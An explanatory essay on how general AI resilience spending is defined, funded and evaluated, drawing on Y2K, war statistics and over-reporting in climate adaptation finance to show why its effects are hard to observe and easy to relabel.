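# Measuring and Accounting for General Resilience Spending Against AI Risks

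## What general AI resilience spending is and what critics say about it

AI resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that people do with AI or that AI systems cause. Governments, charities and AI companies now pay for it under that name, and since 2024 the sums have grown from a few million dollars to pledges in the billions. Some of the money is general resilience spending, which aims to reduce harm from many threats at once, including threats nobody has listed yet.

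Critics say that general resilience spending is hard to evaluate. They say organizations can easily relabel money they would have spent anyway as resilience spending, and that this work can receive funds for years without anyone showing that the risk fell. By contrast, the staff of a program against one named threat, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can state in advance what they will deliver and by when.

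### What counts as resilience

Resilience is often defined as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. For example, a hospital can resist an AI-assisted cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at every login, so that a stolen password alone doesn't open an account. If it has divided its network into segments, it can absorb an intrusion by shutting off the infected part while backup systems keep critical work going. Offline copies of its data let it recover without paying a ransom. If it reports the incident to the responsible authority, other hospitals can adapt their defenses to the attackers' method.

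In that scheme, "adapt" names only the last function. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" more broadly, for anything that lowers the expected harm from a given set of AI capabilities at a given level of spread. It contrasts this with measures that change the capabilities themselves or people's access to them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation acts on the last three steps of the paper's causal chain, in which developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows.

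Their running example is spear phishing, meaning scam emails written for one particular victim. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which discourages attempts (avoidance). It can train employees to spot such emails, so that fewer attempts succeed (defense). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in steals less of value (remedy).

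Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Because measurement is part of this definition, a government that spends heavily but never checks the results has not completed the cycle, which is close to the critics' complaint.

Funders draw the boundary differently from Bernardi and colleagues. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba describes the program he leads at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. He includes "AI model safety", the work of keeping models truthful, reliable and under human control. Much of that work changes the models themselves, so it would mostly fall outside adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it, although they do want independent testing of models to assess risk. *Building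 global resilience to AI risks*, a post by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, uses "resilience" for defenses that take effect once a dangerous AI system is already in use. The same grant can therefore count as resilience for one funder and as something else for another, even if nobody has tried to relabel it.

### A scale from specific to general

General and threat-specific spending differ in degree. DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for dangerous genetic sequences before making them, is near the specific end because it addresses one step on one route to a biological attack. Insurance, ordinary disaster preparedness and public education about AI are near the general end because they might help in almost any crisis.

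Many defenses fall in between because they are general only within one field. Cleaner indoor air works against many airborne pathogens, natural or engineered, even if nobody has identified them, but it does not protect a power grid from hackers. Zaremba prioritizes such biosecurity measures, which he calls "pathogen-agnostic". The OpenAI Foundation has granted $17.2 million to the detection division of SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for signs of new outbreaks, to expand its monitoring and get results faster. SecureBio considers such early warning a critical part of any defense that does not depend on a single AI company's safeguards. Offline backups are similarly general within computer security, since they help after a ransomware attack whether or not the attackers used AI.

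The expected harm from a threat over a year is p × L, where p is the probability that it strikes within the year and L is the loss if it does. The total risk is the sum of these products over all threats. A threat-specific program tries to shrink one product a lot, while general spending tries to shrink many of them a little, including some for threats that no one has thought of and whose p and L no one can estimate. If the future is very uncertain, that is a reason to buy general protection, but it also means that the buyer can't calculate how much total risk the spending removed.

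### The case for spending broadly

Supporters rely most on the argument from uncertainty. Founders Pledge says that a threat-agnostic measure can lower several AI risks at once, which is useful when nobody knows how advanced AI will develop, and that many such measures also protect against pandemics and nuclear war. It adds that resilience is a further layer of protection that still works after prevention has failed, just as a building owner who follows fire-safety rules also installs smoke alarms and extinguishers. The charity also considers the field neglected and thinks resilience may be easier than prevention, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy AI early and because crisis managers already have practices to build on. Its own grant in the area was a modest $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could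 detect and respond to threats from advanced AI.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, such as enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. But the core techniques of AI are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay access by only months, they argue, the urgent task is to use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools, power grids and small government offices. Resilience also avoids the need to place AI companies and their customers under a licensing system that would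 have to grow stricter as models improved.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded by paying people who reported flaws, hardening browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and issuing patches faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Later, tools that found software flaws at a scale no human could match became freely available to attackers, and defenders ended up relying on the same tools. They acknowledge that the transition was rough, and that for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

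Other supporters use different historical examples. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, uses road safety. Deaths rose with the number of cars, then began to fall around 1970 because of seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving, even though the number of cars kept growing. Zaremba cites fire and electricity, which became safe through hydrants, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories.

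These are good examples of adaptation, but they are better evidence for specific defenses, and for defenses that are general within one field, than for preparing for everything. Each concerns a hazard that people could name. Engineers designed the seat belt for car crashes and the circuit breaker for electrical faults, and anyone could track road deaths from year to year. Computer security is broader, but it is still one field.

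Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, better supports the generalists' case. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because damage to roads and railways kept airline employees from getting to work. A program confined to airports would have missed this problem. Failures that spread from one system to another are a reason to look beyond a list of separate threats, though a planner could still respond to this one with a specific measure, such as a plan for moving essential workers.

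In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute governments' limited spending on resilience more to how government works than to the idea itself. Resilience requires legislators to find the money, agencies to work together, and someone to run warning systems and get information to thousands of local bodies. They write that the US government is bad at this after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. Restricting a handful of AI companies, by contrast, takes a single order from the president. Spreading a defense over thousands of organizations avoids a single point of failure, but it may also weaken accountability by leaving funders with no single owner to ask about results.

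### The money so far

The argument that resilience is neglected becomes outdated faster than the other reasons for general spending. The largest sum is the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion, which covers both resilience and medical research. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, a news report from December 2025, described the purpose as health research and "what it calls AI resilience", and noted that the foundation had not said how fast it would give the money away.

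The foundation has since clarified some of this. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. The resilience program began with three areas: children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. By early June Zaremba had added a fourth, cybersecurity, and reported that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5 percent of the joint pledge. He also treats the economic effects of AI as part of the wider resilience agenda, but the foundation runs that work as a separate program, so its total resilience spending depends on which programs are counted.

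Neither Taylor nor Zaremba says how the $25 billion is split between resilience and medicine. The medical side, which began in April 2026 with $100 million in grants, has also been growing. That September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*.

The foundation can afford to spend more. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Its grants that year came to about $41 million. Giving then sped up. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same filing, the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The item gives no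 breakdown by program. At this pace, committing the pledged $25 billion would take roughly 17 years, even if every dollar counted toward the pledge.

Other dedicated funds are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems. It also funds research on societal resilience through its Challenge Fund. Its staff are developing ways to measure AI risks, including experiments on how people use AI in realistic settings. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for work such as watermarking AI-generated media and educating the public. OpenAI has separately committed $50 million to causes that include AI literacy and economic opportunity, and Anthropic has committed $10 million to research and policy ideas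 on AI's economic impact.

AI companies also announce resilience commitments that consist largely of access to their own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026, commits $1 billion in subsidized access to the company's cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships, for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May of that year, opened a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners. Both may do a lot of good. But a billion dollars of discounted software and support is not equivalent to a billion dollars in cash grants, because the figure depends on the price the company sets for its own product, and some customers might have bought the product anyway. Adding such a figure to the foundation's grants would therefore not give a meaningful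 total for resilience spending.

All of this is small compared with investment in the AI industry. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and Stargate, the data-center project that OpenAI leads, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. A funder could see the gap as a reason to give much more to resilience, but couldn't use it to decide which resilience measures to buy.

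### Where the complaints fall

A resilience grant is meant to reduce risk through several steps. Inputs are the money and staff that go into a program. Outputs are what the program produces, such as plans, patches or tested samples. Outcomes are the changes in the world that follow if the outputs work, such as hospitals getting back online sooner or health officials learning of an outbreak days earlier. The last step, risk reduction, is the fall in expected harm compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the program.

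SecureBio's inputs include the $17.2 million. Its outputs would be analyzed samples and faster results, and the outcome would be an earlier alarm in a real outbreak. The alarm would reduce risk only if officials acted on it, acting early saved lives, and no other monitoring system would have raised it just as soon.

The complaint about relabeling concerns the first link. Suppose a ministry reports $100 million of resilience spending, but would have spent $70 million of it on the same computer upgrades under another name. Only the other $30 million is additional, so only that part can have changed anything. Older fields such as climate finance have more evidence than AI does on whether and how much funders relabel spending.

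Critics say it is hard to evaluate how much general resilience spending reduces expected losses. If a program cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, expected losses fall from $500 million a year to $400 million, so the program is worth up to $100 million a year. But in most decades the disaster would not happen with or without the program. An evaluator would have to estimate both probabilities, and would have no basis for doing so if nobody had identified the threat.

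The third complaint, that the money disappears without result, concerns the whole chain. Inputs and outputs are easy to report, and if a funder accepts them as proof of success, a program can meet every target and renew its budget without anyone checking outcomes. Funders could partly address this complaint by changing what they accept as proof.

This critique has no standard statement. Its parts are spread across several fields, and the writers who make them are not all discussing AI or grants. The most developed version concerns banking. ORF America's *How ‘resilience’ became global finance’s mirage of strength* gives the example of British pension funds, which regulators had deemed resilient until 2022, when the Bank of England had to announce a £65 billion emergency intervention to stop a collapse in the government bond market. It also observes that "we measure where we regulate, not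 where risks concentrate," since measures of financial resilience center on banks while more than $70 trillion sits in institutions outside the banking system. The pension funds' score looked fine until the wrong kind of shock arrived, which is worse than having no score because people had relied on it.

A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, a research center at Elon University in North Carolina, writes about life with AI and similarly argues that an organization can install backups, set up redundant routes and minimize its risk scores, yet still be fragile because it has optimized the wrong things. The argument has no data behind it, but it is a reason to doubt the obvious remedy of simply demanding more numbers. It also applies to specific programs, though less strongly, since someone who defends against a single threat has a better idea of what to measure.

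The evidence so far supports much of the critics' case, but not all of it. In 2026 an international scientific assessment of AI safety, guided by more than 100 experts, found that AI resilience efforts were uneven and largely untested. Some measures, such as protocols for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. For most measures there is little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and many have never been systematically evaluated. Their effectiveness is also likely to vary with place, language and income.

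That verdict covers both targeted and general measures. Its examples include DNA screening and media literacy classes, so it doesn't by itself show that money should move from more general measures to more targeted ones. A lack of evaluations also doesn't mean that the measures fail. Research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests that similar measures can make systems less vulnerable and speed up recovery, but nobody has yet shown that the effect carries over to harm from AI, or how large it would be.

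In some cases, it is uncertain whether a project will reduce harm or increase it. An AI tool that finds software flaws so that defenders can fix them will find the same flaws for an attacker. If attackers gain more from the tool than defenders do, the project can deliver everything it promised and still raise expected harm. The computer security record that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is reassuring on this point, at least over the long run. But one study suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

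## Why the effect of resilience spending is hard to observe

A resilience program is worth the losses it prevents in an average year. For each threat, that is the expected yearly harm, p × L (probability times loss), multiplied by e, the fraction of it that the program removes, either by making the threat less likely to succeed or by limiting the damage. Adding up all the threats gives:

yearly risk reduction = Σ (p × L × e)

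Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, used almost the same formula to judge US spending against terrorism. An analyst can at least guess at p and L for a listed threat before any spending. To find e, an evaluator has to compare the world with the program to the world without it, but can observe only one of them.

### One threat or ten

Suppose a country faces ten threats, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss. A focused program cuts the loss from one of them by 20 percent, which is worth 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.20, or $200 million a year. A broad program cuts the loss from all ten by 2 percent each, which is worth $20 million a year per threat, or $200 million in total. If the two programs cost the same, a funder has no reason to prefer either.

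Now suppose evaluators can stage a realistic test of any threat and measure the share of the loss removed to within 5 percentage points. For the focused program, they will get a result between 15 and 25 percent, which is a clear effect. For the broad program, each test will give a result between a 7 percent benefit and a 3 percent harm, so they won't be able to tell whether it works.

Averaging the ten tests helps somewhat. If their errors are independent, the margin shrinks to about 1.6 points and the 2 percent effect is barely detectable, at ten times the cost of a single test. If the errors have a common cause, such as exercise designers who are too optimistic about everything, averaging doesn't remove them. Evaluators would need a margin of half a point to measure the broad effect with the same relative precision that one test gives for the focused effect, which takes about a hundred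 times as much testing.

So critics can be right that a broad program shows no measurable effect, even when it prevents as much harm as the focused one, as its supporters claim.

### Why waiting for disasters does not help

Counting disasters instead of running tests would give an evaluator little evidence, even if the spending had a large effect. Suppose a program that works would halve the yearly probability of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of twenty years without a disaster is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, if the program works, and 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, if it does nothing. After twenty years without a disaster, someone who began with even odds that the program works should now put them at about 55 to 45.

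It would take about 290 quiet years to raise those odds to 95 to 5, and even a working program has only about a 5 percent chance of producing that many quiet years in a row. A more realistic evaluator would allow for some disasters and compare their number with the known baseline of 2 percent a year. The evaluator would need about 900 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the halving while keeping the risk of approving a useless program at 5 percent. The expected number of disasters over that period is 18 without the program and 9 with it. If the baseline were unknown, the evaluator would need roughly 1,800 years of data from before the program and another 1,800 from after it started.

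The same problem appears in real data on war. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6.2 years before 1940 and about every 12.8 years from 1940 on. Many people have attributed this decline to changes in the international order, but when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, most contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from chance, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003.

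An evaluator who knew when a program began would have a somewhat easier task, since Clauset's simulations counted a calm period whenever it occurred. Clauset's results also rule out only a dramatic change, not a smaller one. But large wars are several times more common than the disaster in the example above.

The war data also show why L is hard to estimate. Battle deaths per war ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16 million in the Second World War. When losses vary this much, an estimate of the average depends heavily on whether the record happens to include the worst case. If losses from AI disasters vary as widely, a few decades of moderate incidents would be little help in estimating the largest losses.

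In some fields, observing more cases at once can replace observing for longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that developers would need to drive autonomous vehicles hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to cover that distance, but a company can shorten the time by adding cars. A government that wants to know whether it has made a national catastrophe less likely can't shorten the time this way, because it has only one country.

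Reductions in frequent harms are far easier to detect. The 900-year figure comes from the need for about 18 expected events, so if ransomware shut down 20 hospitals a year, an evaluator could detect a halving in about eleven months. A broad program's effects are still harder to detect, because its effect on any one harm tends to be small and small effects require far more events. An evaluator would need about 140 expected events to detect a 20 percent drop and about 15,000 to detect a 2 percent drop. A fall in common attacks also doesn't prove that a rare, much larger attack has become less likely.

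### AI threats keep changing

These calculations assume that the threat stays the same during the measurement period, but AI threats change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

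A planner using the November estimate would have expected task length to grow about 2.8-fold in a year, while the February estimate implies nearly 6-fold growth. Task length doesn't measure the number of attacks, let alone the damage, but a baseline that goes out of date within three months is a poor guide to what would have happened without the spending.

A changing threat can also hide the effect of a program that works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate yearly risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's hospitals and 2 percent succeed, causing 20 break-ins. AI then doubles the attempts to 2,000, while new defenses halve the success rate to 1 percent. There are still 20 break-ins, but without the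 defenses there would have been 40. Because the published statistics show no change, a legislator could reasonably question whether the spending had any effect.

Counts can also mislead in the other direction. A companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes between AI that makes attacks more likely to succeed, AI that lets criminals launch more attacks, and AI that lets criminals reach larger and better-defended victims. In the last case, the number of break-ins could fall while total losses rise.

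Both methods begin with an estimate of the risk without AI, then ask experts how much AI adds, given evidence such as benchmark scores. This supplies the missing comparison, but by judgment rather than observation. Experiments with people give firmer evidence but are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of whether a model helps people do harm can take months, while models advance from week to week. It proposes using cheaper benchmark tests to predict what a human trial of a new model would find, and saving actual trials for spot checks. This makes the evidence more current but also more dependent on forecasts.

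Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, and with AI the data may be about a threat that no longer exists.

### Dividing the credit

Even if evaluators knew that losses had fallen, they would still have to decide whose work was responsible. Suppose 100 attacks would succeed against an undefended hospital system. Staff training alone would stop half of them, and so would better software alone. With both in place, each stops half of the attacks that get past the other, so 25 succeed.

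The two measures together prevent 75 attacks. Removing either one would let 25 more through, so by that test each deserves credit for 25, and the other 25 go uncredited. If each funder instead reports what its measure would have prevented alone, each claims 50, for a total of 100. An accountant could credit each with 37.5, but that even split is a convention that no amount of extra data could confirm. With dozens of agencies, charities and companies involved, the claims could add up to many times the total benefit even if everyone reported honestly.

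Mueller and Stewart had to assume an answer to a similar question. They supposed that the security measures in place before the attacks of September 11, 2001, together with a more watchful public, had cut the risk from terrorism by 50 percent, and that the new spending had cut it by a further 45 percentage points. They chose the second figure to be a generous estimate of the spending's effect.

They then asked how bad the threat would have to be for the extra $75 billion a year to pay for itself. There would have to be 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would otherwise succeed and cost $100 million each. This is a useful way around the attribution problem, because a reader can see that the figure is absurd without knowing the true value of e. If the spending had removed only 10 percent of the risk, the break-even number would rise to 7,500, which strengthens the conclusion.

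The method works less well when the possible loss is enormous. If an attack would cost $5 trillion, the same spending would break even by preventing one every 30 years. Many funders of AI resilience worry about losses on that scale, and nobody can say with confidence whether such an attack would otherwise happen every 30 years or every 3,000.

Foiled attacks offer better evidence of which defenses deserve credit, since investigators can see who stopped them. Mueller and Stewart note that passengers and crew restrained the men who tried to bomb airliners in 2001 and 2009, and that a street peddler reported the smoking car bomb in Times Square in 2010. The expensive new airport measures stopped none of these attacks. But this evidence favors defenses that act late and visibly, because investigators have nothing to examine when a criminal sees a well-defended network and gives up.

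### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

When preparations prevent a disaster, people may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. The best-known example is the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and on January 1, 2000, almost nothing serious went wrong.

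The people who had overseen the Y2K repairs considered them a success. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, wrote that nobody would ever know the full extent of the threat, because the most critical repairs had succeeded. That may be true, but the overseers would also have had a motive to believe it if the money had been wasted.

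The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the Y2K alarm in print before 2000, thought most of the spending had been unnecessary. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) mainly compares countries. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Neither suffered noticeably more than Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion. Small businesses that had done nothing also reopened in January 2000 with few problems.

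Quiggin also noted that many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and that consultants had predicted 35 percent of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999. On that estimate, 2000 should have had roughly twice as many failures as 1999. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. Quiggin argued that for most systems, waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been enough.

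The Cooperation Center defended the spending by arguing that countries that started late could do the same work for much less, because automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. It added that these countries also knew from others' tests which devices to ignore. If so, Italy doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs, because it benefited from repairs and research done elsewhere. Quiggin replied that this was hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia hadn't waited too if waiting was so cheap.

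The outcome data were also poor. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many incidents there. Companies had no reason to publicize a fault they had quickly fixed.

On balance, the evidence favors Quiggin on the broad search for faulty chips in lifts, vehicles and factory equipment. The Senate committee itself reported that the predicted failure rate for embedded chips had fallen from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent by the end of 1999. The case against repairing old financial software is weaker, because such software constantly calculates with dates. Surveys also found that more than 70 percent of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the new year. How much damage those repairs prevented remains unknown.

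Better evaluation might have narrowed the dispute. Australia's official report on its program was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The US National Research Council later observed that objective retrospective analysis had been limited. One exception it cited found that companies that invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards, which is a real benefit but does not show whether the bug was dangerous.

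Y2K was also unusually easy to evaluate. It involved one known fault and a fixed date, and more than 170 countries prepared to very different degrees. A general AI resilience program has no date after which everyone can check whether the disaster happened.

### Resilience of what, to what?

The remaining obstacle concerns threats that nobody has listed. Ecologists, who adopted "resilience" as a technical term in the 1970s, faced this obstacle as soon as they tried to measure resilience. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argued in *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* that an assessment must specify which state of a system people want to preserve and which disturbances they have in mind.

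One of their examples is a lake that can be either clear or clouded with algae. Phosphorus washing in from farms can turn the clear lake cloudy, and it then tends to stay that way. The resilience of the clear state is the amount of extra phosphorus the water can take before this happens. Phosphorus that has built up in the mud reduces that amount. Scientists can therefore track the danger by measuring phosphorus in the surrounding soil, without waiting for the lake to turn green.

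This works because they answered both halves of the question. They couldn't tell from their measurements whether the lake could survive an invasive fish or a chemical spill.

Whether resilience has improved also depends on what people want to preserve. In the dry grazing lands of New South Wales, shrubs had spread at the expense of grass, and many sheep farmers couldn't make a living from wool. Some switched to goats, which eat shrubs. The region's wool industry had lost its resilience, but livestock farming as a whole was doing better. An AI resilience fund would face the same choice about what to preserve if automation eliminated an occupation and its workers found other jobs.

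Carpenter and colleagues add that a region can survive a drought because the state sends help. The region then looks resilient, but the cost has moved elsewhere. If many regions depend on such help at once, the state may be in trouble. Similarly, a hospital that relies on a national cyber response team could score well on resilience, but the team might be unable to help every hospital if attackers hit fifty in one week.

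General resilience spending is meant to cover some threats that nobody has specified, and an evaluator cannot stage an attack that nobody has imagined. Supporters can partly address this by specifying which function fails instead of what causes the failure. For example, hospital staff can test their backups against the loss of patient records, whether the cause is ransomware, a fire or a faulty AI agent. But someone still has to think of the function, and a threat might cause harm in another way, such as by altering the records so subtly that nobody knows to restore them.

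### Which obstacles are peculiar to general spending

Rarity, changing threats, shared credit and the preparedness paradox make the effects of all work on rare disasters hard to observe. If a company screens DNA orders for ten years and no engineered pandemic occurs, those ten years are no better evidence about the yearly risk than they would be for a general fund. Terrorists might not have tried, or another safeguard might have stopped them. The company can report how many dangerous test orders it caught, which is valuable evidence of how well its screening works but doesn't show how many pandemics the screening prevented.

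Some of these problems are worse for general programs. Money spread over hospitals, power companies and schools mixes with funding from more sources, so it is harder to divide credit among the funders. The preparedness paradox is also worse without a named threat. A screening company, which has one, can at least point to the sequence it blocked.

Effects too small to measure are mainly a problem for general programs whose budgets buy a little protection against everything. If a defense instead covers many threats within one field and removes a fifth of the loss from each, evaluators can detect its effect on any one of them.

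Only the problem of unlisted threats is unique to general spending. A threat-specific program might happen to help against one, but the case for funding it doesn't depend on that. Protection against unlisted threats may be the main reason to fund a general program, and spending more on evaluation won't show how large that protection is.

A funder who requires an observed drop in disasters would therefore have to reject both DNA screening and the general fund. If the funder instead asked for a measurable effect on one listed threat, it would approve the focused program in the ten-threat example and reject the broad one, although each prevents $200 million in losses a year.

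## How existing spending gets relabeled as resilience

The effects of resilience spending are hard to observe, so governments and funders often report how much they spend instead. An outsider can learn something from that amount only if the money pays for resilience and the funder would not have spent it anyway.

Relabeling inflates reported resilience spending. It tends to happen when the spender gains something from a large total, such as meeting an international target or looking responsible; the definition of what counts is wide; the spender classifies its own projects, usually by their stated intent; and no outsider classifies the projects again, which is known as recoding. This can happen without anyone lying. An official filling in a form may ask whether a new road would help people escape a flood, decide that it probably would, and tick the box for resilience.

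Relabeling takes three forms. A spender can count unrelated projects, overstate the relevant share of a project that does help, or rename money it had already committed. Suppose a government reports $100 million of AI resilience spending that includes all three. It spends $20 million refurbishing an office building and $80 million on a hospital records system. Only $25 million of the $80 million pays for backups and security. The government had budgeted $15 million of that $25 million before anyone mentioned resilience, so only $10 million is both relevant and new.

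### The evidence from climate finance

Researchers have measured relabeling best in climate adaptation finance, the money that rich countries and development banks provide to help poorer countries cope with climate change. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year for climate action by 2020, half of it for adaptation, and they report their own progress.

Most governments do so with a three-point scale called the Rio marker. An official gives a project a 2 if adaptation is its main objective, a 1 if adaptation is a significant but secondary objective, and a 0 otherwise. The government then counts the whole budget of a project marked 2 and usually 40 to 50 percent of a project marked 1, though Japan counts 100 percent of both. If a government counts a share c of a project's budget B, but adaptation accounts for a share s of the cost, it over-reports by (c − s) × B.

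For the aid charity CARE's 2021 study *Climate Adaptation Finance*, Hattle, Roy and colleagues reassessed 112 projects from 26 donors in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nepal, the Philippines, Uganda and Vietnam. The donors had reported $6.2 billion of adaptation finance for these projects, about 13 percent of the total for all developing countries in 2013–2017. Local researchers checked whether each project's documents described a climate risk, stated an intention to reduce it, and linked the funded activities to that risk. They then estimated how much of the money was really for adaptation, and concluded that donors had over-reported by $2.6 billion, or 42 percent, and under-reported by $0.2 billion.

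| Project | Reported as adaptation | Estimate by Hattle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: a bridge and an expressway in Vietnam | $432 million | $0 |
| World Bank: rebuilding homes in Nepal after the 2015 earthquakes | $428 million | $100 million |
| Japan: post-disaster loan to the Philippines | $470 million | $250 million |
| World Bank: food and cash for rural Ethiopians | $313 million | $206 million |
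| France: local government finance in the Philippines | $109 million | $16 million |

The bridge and expressway are clear examples of unrelated projects. Japan's aid agency confirmed to CARE in 2019 that neither targeted adaptation, but it did not commit to correcting the figures.

In Nepal, the World Bank overstated how much of an earthquake reconstruction project was climate spending. It counted 86 percent of the $500 million budget, although climate change doesn't cause earthquakes. The project did include some climate-proofing, but the World Bank's split implies spending about $500 to rebuild each home and $3,000 to climate-proof it.

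Japan defended the Philippine loan by arguing that it freed up government money for disaster response. Nobody tracked where the freed money went, and the Philippine government used the loan itself to repay earlier loans, many of them from Japan.

The Ethiopian case is more debatable. Hattle and colleagues argue that handing out food or cash in a drought does not by itself make people less vulnerable to the next one. Someone who counts a reliable safety net as resilience would accept more of the World Bank's figure.

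If donors had over-reported by 42 percent everywhere, the global total for 2018 would shrink from $16.8 billion to $9.7 billion, or to about $10.3 billion after correcting for under-reporting. This extrapolation is shaky, mainly because the sample includes the ten largest projects in each country by design, and nine loans from Japan and the World Bank account for 68 percent of the excess. Those loans show that relabeling can happen on a large scale, but the other 24 donors together over-reported by only 25 percent, or 15 percent after subtracting what they under-reported. The European Union, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden reported less than they could have.

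Borst, Wencker and Niekler, in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, covered far more projects by having a language model do the recoding. They trained it on 4,757 project descriptions that earlier researchers had recoded by hand, then ran it on 46,280 projects that France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US had reported between 2010 and 2019. In 75 percent of cases, the model gave the project a lower marker than the donor had.

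The 75 percent figure is probably too high, because many descriptions are only a sentence or two long and may not mention a secondary aim. To correct for this, Borst and colleagues tested the model on 117 projects that CARE's experts had checked against fuller documents. The model flagged 54 percent of them, while the experts flagged 22 percent. Scaling the 75 percent down in the same proportion gives about 30 percent, plus or minus 12 points. This estimate counts projects, not money, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent. It also isn't independent confirmation, because the correction relies on CARE's own judgments.

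Development banks are supposed to follow a stricter rule and count only the incremental cost of adaptation, meaning what it adds to the cost of a project. They do this by assigning each project an "adaptation ratio", the share they consider adaptation, based on the investment's intent (Verschuur, Ranger and Hall, 2025, *Climate adaptation finance*). The banks' reported adaptation finance quadrupled between 2016 and 2022, mainly because they classified more projects as including some adaptation, while the average amount per project barely changed. In 2023 they widened the definition again to include sectors such as education and health.

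Verschuur and colleagues warn that this system could encourage "box-ticking and mislabeling". *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2025), a Legal Planet blog post on environmental law, says more bluntly that a bank under such a system can continue projects it had already planned and relabel them as adaptation.

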